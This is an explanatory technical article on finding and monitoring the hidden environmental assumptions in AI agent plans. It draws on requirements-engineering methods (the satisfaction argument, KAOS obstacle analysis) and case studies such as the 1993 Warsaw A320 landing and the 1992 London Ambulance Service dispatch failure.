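# Finding and monitoring the hidden environmental assumptions in AI agent plans

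## What a plan takes for granted about its environment

A language-model agent (here, an agent) is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and reading what they return. Its plan is a sequence of these calls. An environmental assumption is a condition outside the agent's control that must hold for the plan to work, such as that a server responds, a file's format matches its extension, or a colleague opens a message. Many of these assumptions are not stated in the plan, and an agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because one of them is false.

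Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Requirements engineering, the part of their field that relates what people want to what software does, grew into a research community in the 1990s and produced methods for recording environmental assumptions, working out how they can fail and monitoring them while a system runs. *Requirements and Risks*, a set of lecture slides by Eunsuk Kang of Carnegie Mellon University, cites a 2007 US National Research Council investigation that attributed only 3% of fatal software accidents to bugs in code and most to a poor understanding of requirements or to usability problems. Those last two causes cover more than false assumptions, so these findings give only a rough idea of how many accidents false assumptions cause.

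### The world and the machine

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the British software engineer Michael Jackson, who set it out in a 1995 book and in a conference keynote that year, *The World and the Machine*. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines the machine as the computer together with the software to be written. It defines the environment as the part of the world that the machine interacts with and where people judge its effects. For a lift controller, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers.

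What counts as environment depends on the job. For developers of an operating system's kernel, it includes the other programs on the same computer. Hillel Wayne's essay *The World and the Machine*, which borrows Jackson's title, suggests treating whatever you directly control as the machine, so a service that belongs to another team is part of the world if that team doesn't respond to your requests.

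A machine's goals concern its environment. A hotel owner wants the lift to arrive when a guest presses the button, and does not care what values the controller holds in memory. But a machine interacts with its environment only through events and states that belong to both, which Jackson calls shared phenomena. For the lift controller, these include switching on the motor and the state of the second-floor sensor. If a guest gives up waiting and walks off, that event belongs to the environment alone, and the controller receives no signal of it.

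A machine brings about something it does not touch by relying on causal chains that the environment already contains. To raise the car to a floor, Jackson's controller sets the motor's polarity upwards, switches the motor on, waits for the floor's sensor to come on and switches the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

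Suppose wear in the winding gear stretches those 8 inches to 12. The controller does what it did before, and the car stops almost four inches too high. In this case the failure is detectable at the boundary, because the sensor switches off again once the car is more than a quarter of an inch above the floor. But none of the four steps makes the controller check for this.

Some events leave no trace that a program could detect. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can do this unless somebody first changes the environment, because ordinary lift equipment has no button or sensor that identifies individual passengers.

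### The satisfaction argument

Jackson and Pamela Zave, then both at AT&T Bell Laboratories, turned the distinction into a test of whether a design is good enough. The test needs three descriptions. The requirement, R, is the goal: a condition on the environment that people want to be true. The specification, S, is what the machine does at the boundary. The third, K, is knowledge of the environment, and University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from Zave and Jackson's 1997 article *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, explains such statements as describing the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. The design passes if

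S, K ⊢ R

which reads: from S and K together, R follows. Authors use different letters (Jackson's own paper has E in place of K), and Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. The more common name is the satisfaction argument. Zave credits the framework with settling exactly what it means to finish the job of requirements engineering.

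The turnstile sign ⊢ stands for entailment, meaning that a reasoner can deduce R from S and K with no further knowledge of the environment. The weaker statement "if S and K are true, then R is true" could itself be a fact about the world that somebody would have to check. Entailment requires every such fact to be included in K. The argument is therefore useful for finding hidden assumptions, because a premise is missing wherever the deduction fails.

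*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates this deduction with a real turnstile at a zoo, whose owner wants entries never to exceed payments. The software can lock and unlock the barrier, and it receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier. It receives no signal when a visitor enters, so "entries never exceed payments" cannot serve as its specification. Under the paper's rules, a specification may mention only what crosses the boundary between the software and its environment, constrain only what the software controls, and depend only on what has already happened.

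The software can count pushes in place of entries because the two alternate, starting with a push. Nobody can push a locked barrier, so the software can limit pushes by keeping the barrier locked when the number of pushes equals the number of coins. Jackson and Zave stress that observation could refute either of these facts about the gate. If a parent carries a child through on one push, two people have entered, but the software has counted one and detects no discrepancy.

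An invented example closer to an agent's work has the same structure. A consultant asks an agent to make sure a client reads a report by noon on Friday. At noon on Wednesday, the agent emails the report as an attachment to the address on file.

- **R:** the client has read the report by noon on Friday.
- **S:** the agent sends the report to the address on file at noon on Wednesday.
- **K:** the address is current, the mail system delivers the message, and the client reads it in time.

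If everything in K holds, carrying out S achieves R. But if the client changed jobs in March and the old employer never closed the mailbox, the mail tool returns a success code and the message arrives, but nobody opens it. R is then false, even though the agent carried out S perfectly and its log contains no error. The agent can truthfully tell the consultant "I have sent the report", but it would need K to say "The client has the report".

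### What an assumption is not

K contains two kinds of statements. A domain property, such as a law of physics, is true of the environment whatever the software does. An environmental assumption has to be true for the plan to work, but it could turn out false, and the software can't enforce it. *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde's review of Jackson's contributions, gives each kind its own place in the satisfaction argument and divides the assumptions further. Some are expectations about how people or devices behave ("the driver presses the accelerator to start"), and others are hypotheses about conditions ("nobody uses the handbrake below −50°"). An engineer can support an expectation with training or a written procedure, and can redesign the system so that it doesn't need a shaky hypothesis, but can't do either with a law of nature.

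Assumptions are also easy to mistake for the explicit preconditions of an action. In the models that van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, describes, each operation carries conditions that must hold before a component may perform it. Programs can often test such a condition at the moment of the call. The email example has all four kinds of statement:

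| Kind of statement | Example | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The client has read the report by Friday noon | The task has failed |
| Domain property | Nobody can read a message before it arrives | The description of the world was wrong from the start |
| Environmental assumption | The client still uses the address on file | The agent can do everything right and the task can still fail |
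| Explicit precondition | The address field holds a well-formed address | The mail tool rejects the call |

The mail tool's test has some value, but a well-formed address may be out of date, and the agent can't learn from a passed test that the client has changed jobs. An assumption can become an explicit precondition if somebody finds a test for it, but most assumptions that cause trouble concern events after the call or conditions the tool can't check.

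### How assumptions stay hidden

The hardest assumptions to handle are those that nobody stated. Van Lamsweerde's example is a car that releases its own handbrake. The controller cannot sense that the driver wants to leave, so it releases the brake when the motor speeds up. The motor speeds up when the driver presses the accelerator, but also when the air conditioner starts, so on a hot day the brake can release while the driver means to stay put. An engineer who asked only about brakes would never have considered the air conditioner, which, as van Lamsweerde remarks, seems unrelated. A monitor could not have caught the problem either, because a monitor needs a stated condition to watch.

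Other assumptions are written down but never checked. Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, describes a lift program that relies on the car being at a floor with the motor off when the program starts. The engineers' formal description of the environment may well assert this, but Jackson would still have the verification tool raise it with the developer, because people easily make false assumptions about a starting state. Similarly, an agent may begin a plan with "assuming the address on file is current" and then send the email without checking. Stating the assumption may help whoever investigates afterwards, but it doesn't help the client. A single search of recent correspondence might have shown whether the address was current.

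Some assumptions were true when somebody checked them but have since become false. The agent confirms the address on Monday, the client leaves on Tuesday, and the email goes out on Wednesday. Wayne gives an example from banking, where a customer with $5 writes two cheques for $4. If the software checks the balance for both cheques before it withdraws money for either, both checks pass and the account ends up overdrawn, even though each check was correct when the software made it. Kang writes that an assumption can become false because the environment drifts, an adversary works to falsify it, or the system's own actions change the conditions it started from. The last of these matters for agents because their early steps often change the files and settings that later steps rely on.

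### Always, eventually and within a deadline

Most of these conditions involve time, and requirements engineers write them in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Three operators are enough for most purposes. P stands for any condition that is true or false in a given state.

- **□P**, "always P": P holds now and in every later state.
- **◇P**, "eventually P": P holds now or in some later state.
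- **◇≤d P**, "P within d": P holds in some state no more than d units of time from now.

In van Lamsweerde's notation a double arrow, P ⇒ Q, abbreviates □(P → Q): whenever P holds, Q holds as well. With these the email example becomes a small proof. Let K contain two statements:

(Sent ∧ AddressCurrent) ⇒ ◇≤1 day Delivered

Delivered ⇒ ◇≤1 day Read

Deadlines add up along a chain, so if the address is current when the agent sends the report, the client reads it within two days, by noon on Friday. The formal version makes explicit two assumptions that the prose version left vague. Delivery and reading must together take no more than two days, so a client who opens email every third day breaks the argument even if nothing else goes wrong. The address must also be current at the moment of sending. The proof doesn't need the address to be current at all times (□AddressCurrent), but Monday's check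 isn't enough.

The choice of operator also determines what observation can show. Observation can confirm "the client will eventually read it" but can't refute it, because the client could still read it later. If the plan assumes "within one day" instead, the assumption fails when the day ends and the client hasn't read it. A single bad state refutes an "always" assumption, but no finite run of good states can prove it. A runtime monitor, a program that observes a running system and reports on a stated condition, therefore needs a third verdict, "undecided so far", besides "holds" and "has failed".

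### When a language model writes the plan

S, K ⊢ R does not depend on who wrote S, but using an agent changes when the plan is made and who can question it. Jackson expects engineers to write K down before the machine exists, and to validate it by careful study and by talking to people who know the domain. An agent composes S during the task and revises it after each tool result. Usually nobody writes K down. It is implicit in the agent's choice of steps, and there may be no person who could object before the agent takes a step it has chosen.

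Jackson's 2006 article borrows the engineer W. G. Vincenti's distinction between normal and radical design. In normal design, engineers build a familiar kind of device, and experience has taught them which assumptions tend to fail. In radical design, they lack that experience because nobody has built such a thing before. An agent's plan for a one-off errand in an unfamiliar company's file system looks closer to radical design, even when each step is routine. The effort of analysis is also harder to justify for an agent's plan. A lift designer makes the satisfaction argument once, and it covers every trip the lift will take. An agent's plan may run only once, so an analysis that takes an engineer a week is impractical.

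Unlike a lift controller, an agent can often read the maintenance log, or choose another route to the goal when a sensor reading looks odd. It can also write out its assumptions in plain English in a few seconds, but the list may be wrong or incomplete. Human engineers can't write a complete list either. Jackson grants that any general statement about the environment may have unlimited exceptions, and that there is no limit to the ways a lift's equipment can fail. Engineers and agents therefore both need to pick out the few assumptions worth checking. Requirements engineers approach this by looking for obstacles, which are conditions that can occur in the environment and would make a goal or an assumption false.

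## Deriving obstacles from a goal: the runway braking example

Van Lamsweerde and Letier proposed deriving obstacles from the wording of the goal, whereas people usually find them by imagining what could go wrong. They introduced the method in *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering* (1998) and gave it its full form in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000). The idea of an obstacle came from Colin Potts, who in 1995 had looked for obstacles informally, by exploring scenarios. Van Lamsweerde and Letier objected that first drafts of goals are too ideal. For example, the goal of a journal's reviewing system may be that every review comes back within four weeks, and engineers then build software around that goal although some reviewers will get the deadline wrong.

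The derivation is part of KAOS, a method for modelling goals. An engineer using KAOS splits a goal into subgoals that together suffice to achieve it, which is called an AND-refinement. The engineer keeps splitting until each subgoal can be assigned to a single component. A subgoal assigned to the software is a software requirement, which is close to what Jackson calls a specification, and a subgoal assigned to a person or device in the environment is an assumption. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend looking for obstacles to these lowest subgoals, because the obstacles found for a vague goal will also be vague.

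### The landing at Warsaw

Their teaching example comes from Jackson's 1995 book, where he based it on a real accident. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. An A320 slows down with its wheel brakes, spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift) and reverse thrust, which directs part of the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's control system keeps the reversers locked until its sensors indicate the plane is on the ground.

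The timings come from the Polish investigators' report, which Peter Ladkin transcribed at the University of Bielefeld (1996). The pilots had added 20 knots to their approach speed because windshear had been reported, and they banked right against a crosswind. The right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway. The recorders registered the left wheels touching down nine seconds later, with 1,275 metres of runway remaining. The reversers would deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. For those nine seconds the crew had no reverse thrust and no way to override this condition. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The investigators identified the crew's decisions after the windshear warning as the cause, and added that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes.

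In Jackson's version, the software enables reverse thrust when it senses that the wheels are turning, but they fail to turn because the plane is aquaplaning, with its tyres riding on a film of water instead of gripping the runway. On the real A320, wheel speed did not affect whether the reversers unlocked. It did affect the spoilers, which would also extend if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. Aquaplaning still contributed to the accident. The causal graph in *The 1993 Warsaw Accident* shows it as a cause of the late wheel braking, and shows the logic of the braking system as a cause of the late spoilers and reversers.

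### Splitting the goal

The goal in the simplified version is that reverse thrust is enabled whenever the plane is moving on the runway:

**G:** MovingOnRunway ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled

The software can't sense directly that the plane is moving on the runway, but it can sense the wheels. The engineer therefore splits the goal at that point:

**Ass:** MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsTurning

**Rq:** WheelsTurning ⇒ ReverseThrustEnabled

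If both hold, G follows, because the two arrows form a chain. A programmer can make Rq true because it is a requirement on the software, but has no control over Ass, which is an assumption about tyres, water and landing gear.

The double arrow means "whenever", so one bad moment is enough to make the assumption false. Its negation is:

**N-Ass:** ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning)

In words, at some time the plane is moving on the runway and its wheels are not turning.

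It does not follow from N-Ass alone that G fails. Rq obliges the software to enable reverse thrust when the wheels turn, and leaves open what the software does when they don't. G fails at Jackson's runway because the software must also keep the reversers locked in flight, and it uses the same signal for this:

ReverseThrustEnabled ⇒ WheelsTurning

With this line added, it follows that there is no reverse thrust when the wheels aren't turning. Van Lamsweerde and Letier don't need the line, because they derive obstacles to the assumption rather than to G itself, but an engineer needs it to judge how much an obstacle matters. The subgoals in an AND-refinement are sufficient for their parent goal but may not be necessary, so a system can sometimes reach its goal even when one of its assumptions fails.

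### The two conditions for an obstacle

Let Dom be the domain properties that the engineer has written down, and let G now stand for any goal, software requirement or assumption. In the notation of the satisfaction argument, a statement O is an obstacle to G if

1. O, Dom ⊢ ¬G (obstruction)
2. O, Dom ⊬ false (domain-consistency)

The first condition means that O and the domain properties together imply that G fails. The second requires O to be consistent with the domain properties, that is, true in at least one possible course of events.

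The second condition removes candidates that satisfy the first but can't occur. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe a device that should raise an alarm whenever it is running and the pressure is too low. Suppose an engineer proposes as an obstacle that the alarm stays silent whenever the pressure is too low during startup, and that at some time the device is both running and starting up with the pressure too low. The goal would then fail. But this device is never in startup mode and running mode at the same time, so the proposed obstacle can't occur and doesn't need to be prevented.

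N-Ass trivially meets the first condition, since it is the negation of Ass. But it is too general to be of much use, because an engineer will also want to know why the wheels might not turn.

### Working backwards through the domain properties

Suppose that the engineer knows three things about wheels:

**D1:** WheelsTurning ⇒ WheelsOut

**D2:** WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬WheelsBlocked

**D3:** WheelsTurning ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning

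Each is a necessary condition. Wheels that are turning on a runway must be out, they can't be blocked, and the plane can't be aquaplaning. None of the three mentions a failure, but each becomes a statement about failure when the engineer reverses it. D1 is logically equivalent to

¬WheelsOut ⇒ ¬WheelsTurning

so wheels that are not out are not turning. The right-hand side of this line also occurs inside N-Ass. The engineer replaces it there with the left-hand side, and the result is the first obstacle:

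**O1:** ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsOut)

The replacement is sound because the left-hand side is enough to bring about the right-hand side. If a plane ever moves along the runway without its wheels out, then it moves along the runway without its wheels turning, and the assumption is false. The same step with D2 and D3 gives the other two:

**O2:** ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsBlocked)

**O3:** ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ Aquaplaning)

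All three can happen. A plane can land on its belly, a brake can seize, and a runway can flood. Working backwards from a failure to a condition sufficient for it is called goal regression, and AI researchers had already used variants of it to make plans. The creative part is coming up with D1 to D3. Once the engineer has written them down, a program could do the substitution.

### Whether the list is complete

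For a safety goal, an engineer will want to know whether these are all the obstacles. A set of obstacles O1, …, On is domain-complete for G if

¬O1, …, ¬On, Dom ⊢ G

which means that the goal follows from the domain properties if none of the obstacles ever occurs. For the runway, the negations of the three obstacles are:

- MovingOnRunway ⇒ WheelsOut
- MovingOnRunway ⇒ ¬WheelsBlocked
- MovingOnRunway ⇒ ¬Aquaplaning

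From these the engineer can deduce that a moving plane has its wheels out and unblocked and is not aquaplaning. The engineer can't yet deduce that the wheels turn. D1 to D3 are no help here, because they run in the wrong direction: they lead from turning wheels to the three conditions. The deduction needs a fourth property that leads back:

**D4:** (MovingOnRunway ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning) ⇒ WheelsTurning

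With D4 in Dom, the three obstacles are domain-complete. Without it, they are three obstacles among an unknown number.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier turn this into a procedure for completing a list. The engineer writes one more candidate, in which the assumption fails although none of the known obstacles is present:

**O\*:** ◇(MovingOnRunway ∧ ¬WheelsTurning ∧ WheelsOut ∧ ¬WheelsBlocked ∧ ¬Aquaplaning)

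Adding O\* makes any list of obstacles complete, because O\* covers every case the list leaves out. The engineer then checks O\* against the domain properties. If they include D4, O\* contradicts it and the engineer drops O\*. If not, the engineer keeps O\* and regresses it further to look for more specific causes.

### The same steps for goals with a target

The runway goal must hold at every moment. Many other goals, including most of those that people give to language-model agents, are about reaching something. In KAOS they have the form C ⇒ ◇T: whenever condition C arises, target T follows sooner or later. The procedure for them is:

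1. Negate the goal, which gives ◇(C ∧ □¬T). At some time C holds and T never comes.
2. Find a necessary condition for T among the domain properties.
3. Replace "T never holds" with "the necessary condition never holds". The result is a candidate obstacle, subject to the consistency check.
4. Repeat with other necessary conditions, or with conditions necessary for those.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier work through a meeting scheduler whose goal is that invited people attend any meeting that they know about and that suits them. Attendance requires that the meeting takes place and that its date and location suit the person. Regression through this property yields two obstacles: the meeting is postponed indefinitely, or a participant becomes unavailable at the last minute. Attendance also requires that the participant has the correct date in mind, and regression through that property yields a participant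 who believes the wrong date. How far to continue is a matter of judgement. They suggest stopping when an obstacle is specific enough for an engineer to imagine it happening and see how to handle it, and being exhaustive only for high-priority goals such as safety and security.

Some of these derivations recur so often that van Lamsweerde and Letier collected them as refinement patterns. They proved each pattern correct once, with a verification tool called STeP, so an engineer can substitute specific conditions without repeating the proof. Two of the patterns fit the emailed report if we ignore the Friday deadline and let C be "the agent has sent the report" and T be "the client has read it". These patterns need one more operator, W, where P W Q ("P unless Q") means that P holds until Q does, or forever if Q never does.

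The **milestone** pattern applies when the system must pass through some condition M on the way to the target:

C ∧ ◇T ⇒ (¬T W M)

The client can't have read the report before the message arrives, so M is "delivered". The pattern splits the failure into two cases. Either the message never arrives, or it arrives and the client never reads it. These cases exclude each other and cover every possibility, so the split is domain-complete without further knowledge of email. Each case will have its own causes and probably its own remedy. A delivery receipt, for example, would help only with the first.

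The **non-persistence** pattern applies when some condition P has to last until the system reaches the target:

C ∧ ◇T ⇒ (P W T)

For the email, P could be "the client still uses this mailbox". The obstacle is that P becomes false before T is reached. A client whose last day at the company is Wednesday may receive the report at noon and never open it, even though the address was current when the agent sent the message.

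### Informal prompts

Most projects will not write their goals in temporal logic. For these projects, van Lamsweerde and Letier offer rules of thumb, based partly on the patterns and partly on experience. Under one rule, the engineer considers three kinds of obstacle for any component that has to monitor or control something to do its part. The Warsaw investigators recorded an instance of each kind, and the component was a person in all three.

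| Prompt | Meaning | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Information unavailable | The component can't get the information it needs | The operating manual contained no method for working out the landing distance at the higher speed |
| Information late | The information comes too late to use | Wind data from the meteorological service reached the control tower with a delay |
| Wrong belief | What the component has recorded differs from the facts | After the right wheels touched, the crew thought that both main legs were on the runway |

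The match shows the kind of obstacle that the prompts are good for finding. But it is easy to fit an accident to prompts in hindsight, so an engineer with this list might still have missed all three. None of the three appears in the runway derivation, because it started from an assumption about wheels.

Wrong belief has subtypes, and several apply to software agents as readily as to pilots. A component may have received information that was wrong from the start or corrupted on the way. It may have drawn a bad inference, confused one item with another of the same type, or mixed up units. Its information may also be out of date by the time it is used. Other rules cover resources that are missing, late or broken, and one restates the non-persistence pattern in plain language. Van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge that the results of using these rules are much less accurate than formal ones,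 and that nothing guarantees they are correct or complete.

### Facts that nobody has written down

The formal method guarantees completeness only relative to what is known about the domain, as Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress. They say the three obstacles are complete if D4 holds, but they don't assert D4, and the Warsaw accident gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose a plane lands banked to the right and rolls for some seconds on its right wheels alone. Its left wheels are out, nothing is blocking them, and they aren't aquaplaning because they aren't touching the water, yet they aren't turning. If "wheels turning" means the wheels on both sides, D4 is false. An engineer who had accepted D4 would have had a valid proof that the list of obstacles was complete, even though the list omitted a landing much like the one at Warsaw.

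The starting assumption can be wrong as well. Because the real reversers depended on the shock absorbers, the assumption to analyse was

MovingOnRunway ⇒ BothShockAbsorbersCompressed

Two conditions are necessary for this: the wheels on both sides are on the ground, and each main leg carries at least 6,300 kg. Regression through these conditions yields two obstacles, a landing on one leg and a landing so fast that the wings still carry most of the weight. Both fit the Warsaw landing. The plane weighed almost 59 tonnes, and little more than a fifth of that, divided evenly between the main legs, would have been enough to unlock the reversers. An engineer who worked from Jackson's simplified account would have found aquaplaning but might have missed both of these obstacles. Both derivations are equally valid, so checking the logic can't show which one describes the aircraft.

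AI researchers called this difficulty the qualification problem. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates it with a rowboat. You need oars and rowlocks to cross a river in one, and they must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other. You can keep adding conditions until the rule for using a boat is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy imagines giving someone a puzzle about crossing a river. The listener objects that the boat might leak and, once the puzzle rules out leaks, that a sea monster might swallow it.

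McCarthy proposed writing a single rule instead of a list: a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. Circumscription is a formal way to conjecture that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If nothing known implies a leak, the reasoner concludes that the boat is usable. This conclusion rests on a guess that the known facts are all the relevant ones. McCarthy adds that a program might carry out a plan based on such a guess at once, or first look for further facts that would change it.

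D4 amounts to the same guess, that nothing else prevents the wheels from turning. But obstacle analysis lists it as a domain property, with the same logical status as statements such as D1 that are true by the nature of wheels. In ordinary logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, so an engineer who learns about banked landings can't repair the analysis by adding a line to Dom. The engineer has to notice that D4 is false and remove it. Under circumscription, by contrast, the conclusion that the boat is usable is withdrawn automatically when the fact that it leaks is added. An analyst who uses van Lamsweerde and Letier's method would do well to mark D4 as a conjecture and record who vouched for it.

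They reply to the charge that the method needs knowledge nobody has written down by saying that the list of domain properties doesn't have to be rich at the start. The engineer learns what to ask by following the procedure. "What has to be true for the wheels to turn?" is much easier to answer well than "What could go wrong on landing?", and a landing-gear specialist could answer it in a minute. If somebody had asked what has to be true for both shock absorbers to compress, anyone who knew the 6,300 kg figure could have supplied the condition that failed at Warsaw. Some evidence suggests that working this way finds more obstacles. On a standard meeting-scheduler problem, van Lamsweerde and Letier derived all 17 obstacles that Potts had found informally and about a dozen others. However, the method's inventors made that comparison themselves, with only one earlier list, and nobody knows how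 many obstacles both lists lack.

The reply is stronger for D1 to D3 than for D4. A specialist can confirm a necessary condition by thinking about that condition alone. To confirm D4, the specialist has to rule out every other reason why wheels might not turn, which is the same problem McCarthy faced with the listener who brought up the sea monster. O\* at least gives the specialist a definite question, which is whether a plane can be moving on the runway with its wheels out, unblocked and not aquaplaning, and the wheels still not turn. Any such case the specialist thinks of is a new obstacle, but failing to think of one doesn't show that none exists.

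An engineer who can't confidently rule out O\* can leave it on the list as an obstacle with no known cause. Its remedy has to work whatever the cause, so better tyres or a better-drained runway wouldn't be enough. A lock that the pilots could override would work, but they could then deploy the reversers in the air by mistake.

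## Obstacle analysis of the London Ambulance Service failure of 1992

The runway example is small enough to check by eye. To test obstacle analysis on a whole system, van Lamsweerde and Letier chose the computerised dispatch system that the London Ambulance Service switched on in October 1992 and abandoned nine days later. An official inquiry had already documented what went wrong, so they could compare the obstacles they derived with what happened.

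### A system that needed near-perfect information

The service covered about 600 square miles and received 1,300 to 1,600 emergency calls a day. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how staff handled these calls on paper. An assistant wrote each call on a form, looked up the place in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. An allocator for one of the city's three divisions chose an ambulance, and a dispatcher telephoned its station or had a radio operator call the crew. The national standard allowed three minutes for all of this.

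The new system cost £1.5 million, according to the Health Secretary's statement in Hansard (1992), and managers wanted it to do most of the work automatically. An assistant typed in the call, and a computerised gazetteer helped find the location. A tracking system reported where each ambulance was, and crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. The software proposed the nearest available ambulance. If it was within 11 minutes of the incident, the assistant could send it at once. Otherwise an allocator decided which ambulance to send.

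The software got its information about the ambulances almost entirely from tracking signals and button presses. The design therefore depended on the environmental assumption that an ambulance recorded as free at a certain place was in fact free and at that place. For this to hold, crews had to press the right buttons in the right order while dealing with an emergency, and radio signals had to get through in a city with blackspots. The inquiry team concluded that the project's staff had not fully appreciated what would happen when the information was less than near-perfect.

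### Two failures with different causes

At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October, the service switched to full automation. It stopped keeping paper records, began allocating ambulances across all of London and moved control room staff to new positions. That day, 81 known problems were still open, two of them in a category that the service had defined as severe degradation.

Staff could cope with the software's mistakes while there were few calls. As calls increased, the inquiry team found, the software had the correct location and status of fewer and fewer ambulances. It sent several to one incident, or passed over the nearest. It also generated exception messages for staff to deal with, and these piled up until they slowed the system and scrolled off the top of the screen. People still waiting for an ambulance rang again, and at the worst point callers waited about ten minutes on average for an answer.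 Frustrated crews may have pressed buttons in the wrong order or taken a different vehicle from the one allocated, which would have made the software's records even less accurate. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* adds that some ambulances took several hours to arrive.

The inquiry team found that the service had carried fewer patients on each of the two days of the breakdown than on an average day that month, although the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, had told Parliament on 28 October that exceptional circumstances were the cause. The team also concluded that the software had, overall, done what its designers intended. They believed that wrong information about the vehicles caused most of the bad allocations, and that errors in the allocation program caused only some.

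The second failure did involve a bug. From 27 October, staff took calls on the computer but printed the details and asked the nearest station for an ambulance. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the system slowed and then froze. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time an ambulance was sent. The standby server should have taken over when the system froze, but its designers had planned for a system without paper. The service had added the printers as a stopgap, and nobody had tested how the printer-based system handled a server failure.

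Nobody has established how much harm the failures did. *Safety failure*, a page on the University of Cambridge's computer science site, repeats a belief that about 20 people died as a result. The inquiry team stated that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, but this does not rule out harm from the delays.

### The goal tree

Van Lamsweerde and Letier reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry report, starting from the common-sense goal that every incident is resolved. The goal for dispatch is that, within 3 minutes of answering a call, the service mobilises an available ambulance that can reach the incident within 11 minutes:

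Responded(call) ∧ About(call, inc) ⇒ ◇≤3 min ∃a: Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ •[Available(a) ∧ TimeDist(a, inc) ≤ 11 min]

Here ∃a means "there is an ambulance a", TimeDist is the travel time to the incident, and the dot • means "in the previous state". The dot is needed because an ambulance stops being available once it has been mobilised. The two limits add up to 14 minutes, which was the national standard for reaching the scene.

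The upper part of the tree looks like this:

- The incident is resolved.
  - Somebody reports the incident.
  - An ambulance intervenes at the scene.
    - An ambulance is mobilised within 3 minutes.
      - The call taker files the incident.
      - The system allocates an ambulance.
      - The allocated ambulance is mobilised.
    - The mobilised ambulance arrives within 11 minutes (crew).
  - The intervention resolves the incident (crew).

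The goal "The allocated ambulance is mobilised" still involves several components. The order could go to a printer at the station or to the terminal in the vehicle, and van Lamsweerde and Letier split the goal until each step belonged to one component. Allocation depends on the software registering when an ambulance has set off, and they split that goal in the same way. The table shows some of the resulting leaf goals, each with one derived obstacle and the matching event from 1992 if they found one.

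| Leaf goal | Responsible component | Derived obstacle | Reported in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order sent to the station | Dispatch software | Order not sent | No telephone line free |
| Order transmitted to the station | Communications network | Order not transmitted | Radio congestion, blackspots |
| Order printed | Station printer | Order not printed | None |
| Ambulance leaves on the printed order | Crew | Another ambulance takes the order | Crews took a different vehicle |
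| Crew acknowledges on the terminal | Crew | Crew presses the wrong button | Crews pressed buttons in the wrong order |
| Acknowledgement sent | Vehicle terminal | Terminal sends another message | None |
| Acknowledgement recorded | Dispatch software | Acknowledgement ignored | System failed to catch all data |

### Why a mobilised ambulance might not arrive

The 11-minute leaf shows how the derivation rules work on a larger case. The goal is:

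Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ TimeDist(a, inc) ≤ 11 min ⇒ ◇≤11 min Intervention(a, inc)

Its negation is that, for some ambulance and some incident, the ambulance is mobilised close enough but 11 minutes pass without an intervention:

◇(Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ TimeDist(a, inc) ≤ 11 min ∧ □≤11 min ¬Intervention(a, inc))

Van Lamsweerde and Letier then applied the non-persistence pattern and found two conditions that must hold until the ambulance arrives. The ambulance must stay mobilised for this incident, and its travel time to the incident must keep falling. Either condition can fail before then, which gives two obstacles. In the formulas, P U≤d Q ("P until Q, within d") means that Q comes true within d and P holds until then.

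**Mobilisation retracted:** ◇(Mobilized(a, inc) ∧ TimeDist(a, inc) ≤ 11 min ∧ (¬Intervention(a, inc) U≤11 min ¬Mobilized(a, inc)))

The formula for **stopped or going the wrong way** is the same, except that the last part becomes "the travel time is no shorter than in the previous state".

They refined these with further regression, patterns and rules of thumb into a tree of causes:

- The mobilisation is retracted.
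  - The ambulance's destination changes, for example because the crew confuses two locations.
  - The crew forgets the destination.
  - Somebody cancels the mobilisation.
- The ambulance stops or goes the wrong way.
  - It stops because of a breakdown, an accident or traffic.
  - It goes the wrong way because of a diversion, or because the crew is lost in unfamiliar territory.

Unfamiliar territory was a problem for ambulance crews in 1992. The old system normally kept ambulances within their own division. The new one allocated the nearest available ambulance wherever its station was, so crews often worked further and further from home. Other branches of the analysis cover obstacles outside the dispatch software, including an ambulance without enough equipment for all its patients and a hospital without a free bed.

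The formula for the second obstacle is too broad. An ambulance that is six minutes away and waits for one minute at a junction satisfies the formula, but can still arrive in seven minutes. The derivation is valid only because van Lamsweerde and Letier accepted as a domain property that the travel time keeps falling until the ambulance arrives. Like D4 in the runway example, this is a premise about the world, and it isn't true in city traffic. A program that monitored the formula as written would raise an alarm whenever an ambulance stopped at a red light.

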